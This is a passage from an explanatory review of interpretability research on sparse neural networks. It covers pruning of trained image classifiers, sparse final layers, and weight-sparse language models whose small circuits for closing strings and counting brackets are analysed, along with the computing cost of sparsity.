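Penalties on individual neurons might also overlook modules that already exist. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for modules after rotating a network's activations, which re-expresses them along new perpendicular directions without losing information. A module found this way can be spread over every neuron in a layer, so an ordinary network could have separate parts and still score badly on clusterability. Finding these modules would help people divide up the work of explaining the network, but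 each module could still involve thousands of weights.

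## Sparsifying vision and text classifiers after training: unit tests and human studies

Engineers routinely prune trained networks to save memory and computing time, and they can often delete most of the weights with little loss of accuracy. If pruned networks were also easier to understand, there would be less need for penalties during training. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, and pruning alone seems to help little. The evidence is better for making only the last layer sparse, and it includes experiments in which people predicted what a network would do.

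### Counting readable units after pruning

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether deleting weights would expose a simpler function, force the network to compress its concepts until they became indistinct, or make no difference. They tested ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each round, they deleted the 20% of the remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained and accuracy still matched the original network's. With 10% left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and further pruning reduced it faster.

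To decide which units were readable, they used *network dissection*, which runs the network on images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the pixels where the activation is in the top 0.5% of that unit's values across the images. The unit's score for a concept is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are either. A unit counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05 for at least one concept. Suppose 1,000 pixels are marked for a unit, 2,000 are labelled "dog", and 200 are both. The score is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as interpretable even though 80% of its marked pixels lie outside the dogs.

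Frankle and Bau applied this test to 2,048 units near the end of the network and found that pruning did not make more of them interpretable. In all three training runs, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually along with accuracy. After they had deleted 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still passed, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

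This test could miss some improvements. It counts a polysemantic unit that responds to dogs and three other things the same as a unit that responds only to dogs. Pruning also deletes connections, so any benefit might lie in how units relate to one another, which network dissection doesn't examine. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) likewise states that sparse weights simplify the analysis of relationships between neurons but may leave individual neurons no easier to interpret.

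### Other measures of pruned networks

A different unit test gave a similar result for GoogLeNet, another image network. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) used a score that estimates how easily someone could predict a unit's response to a new image from examples that activate it strongly or weakly. The score's correlation with the pruning rate was only 0.092. Networks with 0.1% accuracy, which is chance on ImageNet, could also score well. A unit that detects red is easy to predict even in a network that can't classify images, so a high score doesn't mean that people understand how the network makes correct decisions.

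Other studies examine *saliency maps*, which show the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a smaller ResNet trained on ten ImageNet classes. Deleting 10% to 20% of the weights concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. But when they grouped the network's activations into concepts for the class "parachute", the concepts began to mix with unrelated textures and water scenes at 30% pruning. Accuracy did not reveal this mixing, since it was 85.6% at that level, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network. At 70% pruning, accuracy was still 84.0%, but most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant. This part of the study is only suggestive because it relied on visual inspection of a single class.

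Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each map falls on the labelled object. This score and accuracy improved together at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50, but the researchers found no such level for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Because the score is higher when a map highlights the object, a faithful map would score badly if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

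*Less is More* (Weber, Merkle and colleagues, 2023) tested how pruning affects explainability in a pre-study and two experiments with people. According to Cassano and colleagues' summary, light pruning made an image network seem more explainable and heavy pruning made it seem less so. People's impression that a network is explainable is weaker evidence than their ability to predict what it will do, because a tidy map can be convincing but wrong.

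Pruning can also make interpretability tools that worked on the original model less effective. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) tests existing sparse autoencoders on pruned language models and finds that they work less well, especially when pruning simply deletes the smallest weights. Pruning methods that also use the activations do less damage. The paper does not retrain the autoencoders, so new ones trained on the pruned models might still work well.

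Pruning seems to remove complexity on one measure. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction as the sum of effects from combinations of inputs. For example, the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" together raise a language model's confidence that the next word is "conductors". In two image networks, light pruning mainly removed combinations of four or more image patches. About half of these raised the score for the correct class and half lowered it, so they largely cancelled out. Accuracy fell noticeably only when pruning began to remove combinations of one to three patches. But pruning can also create new combinations, so the list of combinations doesn't necessarily get shorter. Like an imitating decision tree, the list describes how outputs depend on inputs but leaves out the mechanism.

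### Circuits in a pruned vision transformer

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured the mechanism more directly by comparing circuits in dense and pruned versions of DeiT-III, a vision transformer. The pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights whose size multiplied by the incoming activation is smallest. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the network further to recover accuracy.

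The study includes a control that earlier work often lacked, a dense network given the same further training but no pruning. One measure of how well important neurons distinguish their class fell from 0.853 to 0.773 in this control, compared with 0.791 in the network with 70% of its weights removed. Without the control, the loss from extra training would appear to have come from pruning.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang used mean ablation to search for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision, much as Gao and colleagues do to isolate a task's circuit. Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they all matched their own models' decisions to the same degree.

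The dense network's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, compared with 15.8% at both 70% and 90% pruning. A measure of how cleanly the weights divide into groups doubled at 70% pruning and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Accuracy fell by only a few points at 70%, but at 90% it dropped from 83.7% to about 62%. Zhang's result is a reason for caution about the cluster penalties discussed earlier, because the weights became much more modular while the circuits got no smaller.

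The conclusion depends on counting nodes. The pruned circuits were about three and nine times smaller when measured in weights. Zhang counts nodes because they are the units a reader has to interpret, and the weight count fell only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The conclusion also depends on the choice of ablation. In a smaller test that replaced nodes with their activations on other images, one of the 90% pruned models no longer had clearly larger circuits than the dense model. None of the alternative settings Zhang tested gave the pruned circuits clearly fewer nodes.

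A further test suggests that the circuits contain the weights each class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without further training, then restored the deleted weights inside one class's dense circuit. Across the classes, this reversed 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the correct class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when its circuit was restored.

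Average accuracy can hide such losses. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) looks for images on which groups of pruned and unpruned networks usually disagree. Eighty-five volunteers labelled 1,230 images without knowing which ones caused disagreement, and they found those images noisy or atypical more often than the others. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to image corruption.

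Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning after training removes parts of a computation that developed in a dense network. That would explain why sparse training has produced smaller circuits in language models, but Zhang did not test this by training DeiT-III with sparse weights.

### Making only the last layer sparse

In an image classifier, the last layer gives each class a score by adding up features from the layers below, each multiplied by a weight. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, so with 1,000 classes its last layer has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left everything below this layer unchanged and refitted the layer with a penalty called the *elastic net*:

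prediction loss + λ × [α × L1 + ((1 − α)/2) × L2]

The L1 part makes the layer sparse, the L2 part makes closely related features enter it together, and α sets the balance between them. Wong and colleagues start with λ so large that every weight is zero, then lower it in small steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous one. This produces a *regularisation path*, a series of 100 layers from empty to almost dense, and the user can choose among them. Fitting one linear layer is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as training a full network can. Computing the whole path for ImageNet took about six hours.

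Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. They also tested each layer with only its strongest features, ten per class for images and five for text. The text classifiers are versions of BERT, a language model, and chance accuracy on their tasks is 50%.

| Task | Dense layer | Dense, strongest features only | Sparse layer | Sparse, strongest features only |
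|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

On sentiment, the dense layer's five strongest features predict little better than chance, so reading only those can mislead, while the sparse layer's top five account for all its accuracy. On scenes, however, sparsity lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points and brought little benefit, because ten features from the dense layer were already enough to predict well.

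### What people could do with the shorter list

Wong and colleagues tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, could predict a network's behaviour. Each worker saw synthetic pictures of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct choice was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. Each kind of layer had 1,000 tasks. Up to five workers did each task, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the answer.

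Votes were correct 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, where chance was 33.3%. When the correct photograph showed an object from a different class, votes were still correct 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense layer, so workers were doing more than recognising the hidden class.

The sparse layer had an advantage partly because the workers saw a larger share of it. Five features were a reasonable sample of the about 39 it used per class in this experiment, but five of 2,048 reveal very little. This is a real benefit of a short list, but it doesn't show that the individual features are clearer. The task was also much easier than predicting the network's answer among 1,000 classes, because the three photographs had well-separated probabilities.

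Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist deliberately altered images because pictures of its features are easier to recognise. With a dense layer, this network's accuracy was 61.2%, about 13 percentage points below the standard network's. The sparse layer lowered it to 57.7%, so most of the lost accuracy came from making the features recognisable.

Another experiment tested the standard network's features one at a time. Workers saw six photographs, three from each of two classes that shared a feature, and said whether the photographs had a common pattern. They identified one in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense layer, which is better evidence that sparsity selects clearer features. In an experiment on mistakes, workers judged that the feature responsible for an error matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. This suggests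 that people can make sense of many errors, but this experiment did not include a dense layer for comparison.

The most useful practical result came from reading the text classifiers. One version of BERT had received extra training to stop it treating words about identity as signs of toxicity. From its sparse layer, Wong and colleagues found that it now treated them as evidence *against* toxicity. When "christianity" was added to toxic comments that the sparse version had correctly flagged, its answer changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. With its original dense layer, the model classified 62.2% of these comments as non-toxic, so it had the same fault, but the fault was hard to see in the dense layer.

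### A short list of unexplained features

Later methods shorten the list further. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with only 0.24% of the last layer's weights nonzero, which would be about five features per class if there are 2,048 to choose from. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same number of features, because classes with fewer make their features less general. The version described in *MonoQPM* (2026) typically uses at most five per class, all with a weight of 1, and then retrains the features to suit their assigned classes. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies this method to a large general-purpose image model. Unlike Wong and colleagues' method, the retraining changes the layers below the last one, but those layers can remain dense.

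A classifier can use most of the available concepts across all classes even when each class depends on only a few, as happened in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024). Sparse weights also made the classifier rely too heavily on a single concept. The proposed remedy limits the number of concepts used for each image and randomly switches some concepts off during training.

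Pruning for compression keeps whatever weights preserve accuracy, even if the resulting circuit is tangled. A sparse last layer shortens what a person has to read, from 2,048 features per class to perhaps 25. But when one of those features seems to detect feathers and counts towards "quill", the reader still doesn't know how the network detects feathers or what else activates the feature. The pictures show only what activates it most strongly. Elhage and colleagues came to see the same weakness in their ratings of neurons.

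## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues make the whole network sparse during training. A neuron with only a few connections can exchange information with only a few channels of the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than necessary. By contrast, a sparse last layer leaves the layers beneath it dense, and pruning a vision transformer after training left its circuits with about as many nodes as before. Gao and colleagues first released the work in November 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

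### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they process up to 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. About 10 billion tokens of it are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code.

Each training step begins with an update by AdamW, a version of gradient descent that sets the size of each weight's change from running averages of its recent gradients. Under the *top-k* method, the computer then ranks the weights in each matrix by absolute size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are now 0.90, −0.40, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.88, −0.35, 0.36 and 0.01. The computer keeps 0.88 and 0.36 and sets the other two to zero,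 so a new connection replaces an old one. It still calculates gradients for the weights at zero, so any of them can return, but only if a single update makes it large enough to rank among those kept.

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights nonzero, so training can't move connections from one layer to another. The rule also covers biases and token embeddings. Gao and colleagues can therefore widen a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights exactly constant. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

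Training starts with a dense network, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models). A matrix with 1,000,000 weights that will end with 1,000 nonzero can keep about 500,000 a quarter of the way through training and 1,000 from the halfway point on. Gao and colleagues found that tightening gradually helped substantially, but only when they also raised the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. Cutting the nonzero weights to a quarter therefore doubles the learning rate. Some much faster schedules ended with a similar loss.

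The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a layer reads, processes or writes values, the models keep only the quarter with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. This limit does not apply to the residual stream, but the stream also became sparser when the weights did, with more values near zero and a few large ones. The models normalise values by rescaling them without subtracting their average, so that a channel at zero stays at zero.

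Each model keeps one dense part, a table that raises or lowers the score of every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow one another. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The smallest weight count in the study is 0.9 million, so the count evidently excludes the table. Wu and colleagues' path lengths likewise excluded a hidden Markov model, but the omission matters less here because the table uses only one token. If a task depends on an earlier token and both versions of the prompt end with the same token, the table gives both the same scores.

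Some of the other settings are less principled. Gao and colleagues forced every neuron and attention channel to keep at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons would die. This raised the loss, and they are not sure they would do it again. A bug also made the biases and token tables become sparse rather suddenly partway through training. They left it in because fixing it seemed to make the results very slightly worse.

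### Top-k and the L0 penalty

The main alternative to top-k is the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, which let gradient descent reduce the expected L0. Each weight is multiplied by a gate value drawn at random between −0.1 and 1.1, then clipped to between 0 and 1. For an evenly balanced gate, about half of all draws end at exactly 0 or 1, and the rest scale the weight down.

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on a small language-modelling task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, even with two changes meant to help them. Under a strong penalty, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so Gao and colleagues set a minimum value for the penalty, below which switching off more weights brought no further reduction. They also started training with a fixed share of the gates open, whereas Louizos and colleagues had started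 all the gates at roughly the same value. An earlier comparison on machine translation also found no advantage for the gates.

A small gap on one toy task is weak evidence that top-k is better in general. But top-k makes it easier to compare models with the same L0, because it fixes the number of nonzero weights exactly, without a search for a suitable λ.

### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

To measure how tangled a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and in another it has to tell from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it. In others it has to decide whether a loop needs "in" or a colon next, or which variable name completes a swap of two variables. The prompts come in pairs that are usually almost identical.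 In the quotation task, for example, the two prompts differ only in the opening mark.

The next step is to find the smallest circuit that still performs each task. Every node gets an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally, and if it is negative, mean ablation switches it off. Training adjusts these numbers, and leaves the model's weights alone, to minimise

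task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c starts at about 0.0001. The number of nodes changes in jumps, as L0 does, so Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a smooth curve when they calculate the changes.

The formula uses a penalty, but the last step sets a limit by searching for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%, while guessing between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. Before measuring the loss, the computer rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores, because pruning often leaves them too weak or too strong. This correction allows a circuit to pass even if its uncorrected scores are badly calibrated, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether it is justified in general.

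The size of the circuits found depends heavily on how thorough the search is. An automatic tuner runs the pruning 256 times for each of the 20 tasks, or 5,120 times per model. The first runs generally produce poor circuits, but the circuits improve dramatically by the end. A simpler method, keeping the nodes ranked most important by a gradient calculation, produces much larger circuits at every target loss. A large circuit can therefore result from a weak search as well as from a model whose computations are hard to separate.

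Each circuit has to use the same nodes for every prompt in the task and every token in each prompt. Gao and colleagues stress that their circuits are global in this sense, whereas some other methods build a separate circuit for each prompt. Earlier circuits made from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

Freezing nodes at their averages also identifies parts of the mechanism that *activation patching*, another common method, misses. Activation patching replaces a node's activation with its value from the other prompt in the pair. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching leaves any node that carries the name unchanged, so a search based on patching would never identify that node as necessary. Gao and colleagues tried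 patching in early experiments and got good scores more easily, but they found the circuits unsatisfying when they examined them.

### Circuits sixteen times smaller

In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks. The gap was about the same at every target loss they tried, and they could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by making them larger.

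The sixteenfold difference is in the number of edges, and part of it probably arises because Gao and colleagues prune nodes rather than individual edges. Almost none of a dense model's weights are exactly zero, so if 30 nodes feed 30 others, 900 edges join them. A sparse model might join the same nodes with 40. Pruning only nodes leaves all 900 edges in the dense circuit, including those with weights too small to matter. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly, and doing so might narrow the gap. A circuit with fewer edges also may not have fewer nodes, since the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had several times fewer weights but the same number of nodes.

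The edge count is still meaningful, because someone who wants to account for every connection in a circuit has more to explain when there are 900 of them. And unlike Zhang's pruned networks at 90% sparsity, the two models here perform equally well overall. But the sparse model takes far more computation to train and run than a dense model of the same ability.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. Although the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the model's nodes, performance on the tasks collapsed without them. Removing larger and more accurate circuits hurt performance slightly more.

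Pruning could mislead if a model contained two separate mechanisms for closing strings and pruning kept only the smaller. Deleting that one would then do little harm, because the other would take over. The collapse shows that no complete backup exists, but not that the nodes do the same thing in the full model as they do alone. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but argues that the nodes may behave differently in the two settings.

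### How the model closes a string

The quotation task has the simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe. Given text such as `print("Circuit sparsity`, the model must predict either `")` or `')`. The opening parenthesis and quotation mark form a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the model has to find that token and use the same type of quotation mark.

According to OpenAI, the token's starting values record the type of quotation mark in two residual channels, one for single marks and one for double. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write to two more, numbered 985 and 460. Channel 985 in effect holds the sum of the two signals, so it is positive after either type of opening mark and detects quotation marks in general. Channel 460 in effect holds the double signal minus the single one, so it records the type by being positive for a double mark and negative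 for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 completes the computation, using channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so a token scores highly if its key is large, which is true only of the opening quotation mark. If that token scores 6 and 19 other tokens score 0, the opening mark gets 403/(403 + 19) of the attention, or about 95%, since e⁶ is about 403. The head therefore copies that token's value, almost unchanged, to channel 83 of the last token's residual stream. A positive value there raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

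Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges in the circuit. Only five residual channels take part, but they make up seven of the nodes because a channel is counted once where a layer writes to it and again where a layer reads from it. The other five nodes are two neurons and the query, key and value. Three of the edges belong to the attention head (into the key, into the value, and out to channel 83), and the other six belong to the MLP. Gao and colleagues show the whole circuit in one diagram, with every weight, and say the circuit does the task almost perfectly.

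They also looked at how the nodes activate on ordinary code. Channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they picked this example because it is so clean, and some of the circuit's nodes don't respond to a single concept outside the task.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 might matter on code that the task doesn't include. Real programs often contain several strings, and if an earlier double-quoted string came before a single-quoted one, a head that attended equally to both opening marks would average a positive and a negative value to nearly zero. The model would have to give the recent mark more weight. Gao and colleagues mention that some keys in their models grow steadily along the text, which favours recent tokens, but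 none of the nine edges, as they describe them, does this. They are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following edges, without data from the task, because 41 is a manageable number.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket, if the list is flat, or two, if it is inside another list. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" of the following account, slightly less confident than they are about quotation marks.

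An opening bracket's embedding marks it in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these into one value that is large on opening brackets. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same score and the head averages this value over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "list depth". The average is twice as large with two opening brackets among 20 tokens as with one.

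A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an *attention sink*, a fixed score that competes with the tokens' scores and lets the head attend to nothing. If the sink's score is 10 and there are 20 tokens, each scoring 5, the tokens together get about 12% of the attention. If the average in channel 1249 doubles, the query doubles and each token's score rises to 10, so the tokens together get about 95%. The head then writes a strong signal to another channel, and the model closes two brackets. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

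As described, though, channel 1249 holds the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets, not the depth of the list. Nothing in the circuit subtracts brackets that have already been closed or ignores those outside the list. The depth label fits the task's prompts, where more opening brackets mean a deeper list, but the mechanism should fail on prompts where the proportion of opening brackets doesn't match the depth.

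Gao and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, they put a comment with an unmatched opening bracket before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. In the second, they made a nested list very long. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. With lists of up to about 70 elements, it started closing long ones with a single bracket, and its errors followed the decline in channel 1249. Both the full and pruned models made these errors.

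These failures are among the best evidence in the study, because the circuit predicted them without having been trained or selected to do so. A decision tree fitted to imitate the model can also predict its outputs, but only on inputs like those used to fit it. With the circuit, the researchers could use their knowledge of the mechanism to choose new inputs to try.

Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the weakness does not come from sparse training. The dense models may well count brackets by averaging too, but other mechanisms might also weaken as a list grows, because attention always divides a fixed total among the tokens. Confirming that the dense models average would require finding the circuit inside them. Gao and colleagues began work on a related problem by training sparse models linked to an existing dense one.

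The simplified circuit also depends on some manual changes. In the model, layer 3 strengthens the signal in channel 1249 and a late MLP layer strengthens the final answer. Gao and colleagues regard both steps as redundant, so they removed them and scaled up the earlier signals to compensate. To check the layer 3 change, they replaced that layer's contribution to channel 1249 with a multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. Averaged over ordinary code, this raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the replacement captures most of what layer 3 adds. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

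### Remembering what a variable is

The third circuit is only partly understood. The program sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and some lines later the model has to continue with the operation that suits the variable's type. Gao and colleagues believe the model does this in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token that holds the empty set or string. Later, when the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to that earlier token, which now carries the same name, and copies its type to the later position.

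The first hop is needed because the name and the value are separate tokens. When the model later looks up "current", matching the original name would not give it the type, so the name must first be copied to the value's token. The circuit uses seven attention channels. Gao and colleagues provide only a rough schematic of it and do not work out every weight.

### The edges that remain

The bracket and variable circuits come from the same model, which has about 400 million parameters, including those that are zero. Its weights are public in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. The table shows how many edges join the described parts of each circuit to the rest of the network.

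| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | Edges attached to the described parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 4 | 283, plus 1,217 on parts left out |
| Type of a variable | Not stated | 100 |

The bracket circuit looks even simpler than the quotation circuit because its explanation covers only four edges, but the channels it uses have about seventy times as many. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They think it would be hard to find this circuit or the variable circuit without data from the task. A reader who started from the weights would have no obvious reason to pick out those four edges. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* applies the harder test of explaining single weights across all the training data.

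The three circuits are also unusually favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose them for their apparent simplicity. Each still took about a researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking each node's description by changing its activation. Most models in their capability plot average between 500 and 4,000 edges per circuit. Nobody has shown that a person could explain a circuit of that size in a reasonable time, even though it is much smaller than its dense counterpart. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models.

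AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao and colleagues' summary, asked how the method could scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that the circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large and that people might need automated tools to read them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

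An edge count also doesn't measure how much information each node carries. If a node's exact activation matters, an explanation has to cover why it takes that value as well as when it switches on. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing every node in each circuit with a switch between two values, tuned to preserve performance as well as possible. The average task loss rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, so many circuits rely on finer differences.

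The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally coped better with the switches, even though fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits. This may be because a network with few connections has to send more information through each one. A node that needs more than two values isn't always hard to understand, though. For example, one node in the bracket task has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

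## What weight sparsity costs in capability and computing

The sixteenfold difference in circuit size comes from comparing models with the same pretraining loss, so it leaves out the computation needed to get the sparse model to that loss. A model with most of its weights at zero predicts worse than a dense model of the same total size, and has to be much larger to match it. Because current chips normally take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, the larger model also needs much more computation. This is the main reason Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

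### Widening the model

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size trades capability for interpretability. Gao and colleagues improved this tradeoff by widening the model while keeping the same number of layers and nonzero weights, which both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits.

The loss can fall because a wide model can reproduce any narrower one by leaving its extra neurons and channels unconnected, and training can also choose from many other arrangements to put connections where they help most. The circuits shrink because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons. If 10,000 neurons share a million incoming weights, each has 100 on average, but with 40,000 neurons, each has 25. Two concepts that shared a neuron in the narrow model can then have one each.

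This argument concerns what a wide model can represent, but training may not find the best arrangement. For example, many neurons in the sparse models end up dead, which wastes some of the added width. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge", and Barez and colleagues still describe it that way. Gao and colleagues hope sparse models can eventually match the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Removing the remaining polysemanticity might also require far wider models, since sparse autoencoders have up to millions of units and the sparse models have thousands of channels.

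### Where the trade gets more complicated

Longer training usually improves a language model, and the only drawback is the extra computing time. Training the sparse models on more tokens lowered their loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger, so it did not improve the trade-off between the two. Gao and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model that trains for longer learns more exceptions and finer distinctions, and computes them with the same nodes as the simple rule.

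Activation sparsity, which silences some of the nodes on each input, improved the frontier between loss and circuit size, but silencing too many nodes produced models that other settings beat on both. Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse weights allow more nodes to be active at once without becoming polysemantic, so there is less need to silence them.

The best number of nonzero weights also depends on how interpretability is measured. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but their nodes were harder to replace with two-valued switches. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the loss and made circuits smaller. It also generally made nodes easier to replace with switches, although the results were noisy. None of the other changes improved all three.

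Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measure what activation sparsity costs when the weights stay dense. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each MLP layer and the number allowed to be active on each token. The loss roughly followed the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 (the number of residual channels) and K is the number active. Reducing K raises the loss, and increasing M lowers it again. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

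Moving from no limit to 8 active neurons reduces performance more than that. The main sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer to reach about the same loss as a dense model with 1,024, but its neurons are easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to judge whether the neuron was active on new examples. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model with equal loss, where chance was 50%. It was right 67% of the time for a dense model with 8,192 neurons, so width alone explains little of the gain. Part of the gap may arise because a neuron in the sparse model is active on only about one token in a thousand, which could make it easier to tell when the neuron is active.

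Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. By their measure of association, 80% of each dense neuron's activity came from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined patterns involving body parts, verbs and expressions of time. The sparse model's extra width allows such patterns to have separate neurons.

However, these neurons still connect to all 256 channels. The circuits look small, with a median of 12 neurons, but unlike Gao and colleagues' circuits, each explains the model's behavior on only one prompt and doesn't break the attention heads into smaller parts.

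### Why scattered zeros suit GPUs badly

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the chip multiplies by every weight, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero and add nothing to the result.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, can't easily skip those multiplications. Most of their speed comes from *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply whole rectangular blocks of numbers. The chip copies a block of neighbouring weights into fast memory, multiplies it and reuses the numbers several times before fetching more. The chip can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. Suppose each block contains 64 × 64 weights, or 4,096, and 1 in 1,000 is nonzero at random. The average block then has about four nonzero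 weights, and only about 2% of blocks contain only zeros, so skipping those blocks would save about 2% of the work even though 99.9% of the weights are zero.

The alternative is to use the GPU's general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, which can process the nonzero weights one by one. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while everything else on the chip manages about 60 trillion. If a matrix needs N operations and a fraction d of its weights is nonzero, the ideal times in seconds are

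tensor cores, all weights: N / (989 trillion)

CUDA cores, nonzero weights only: d × N / (60 trillion)

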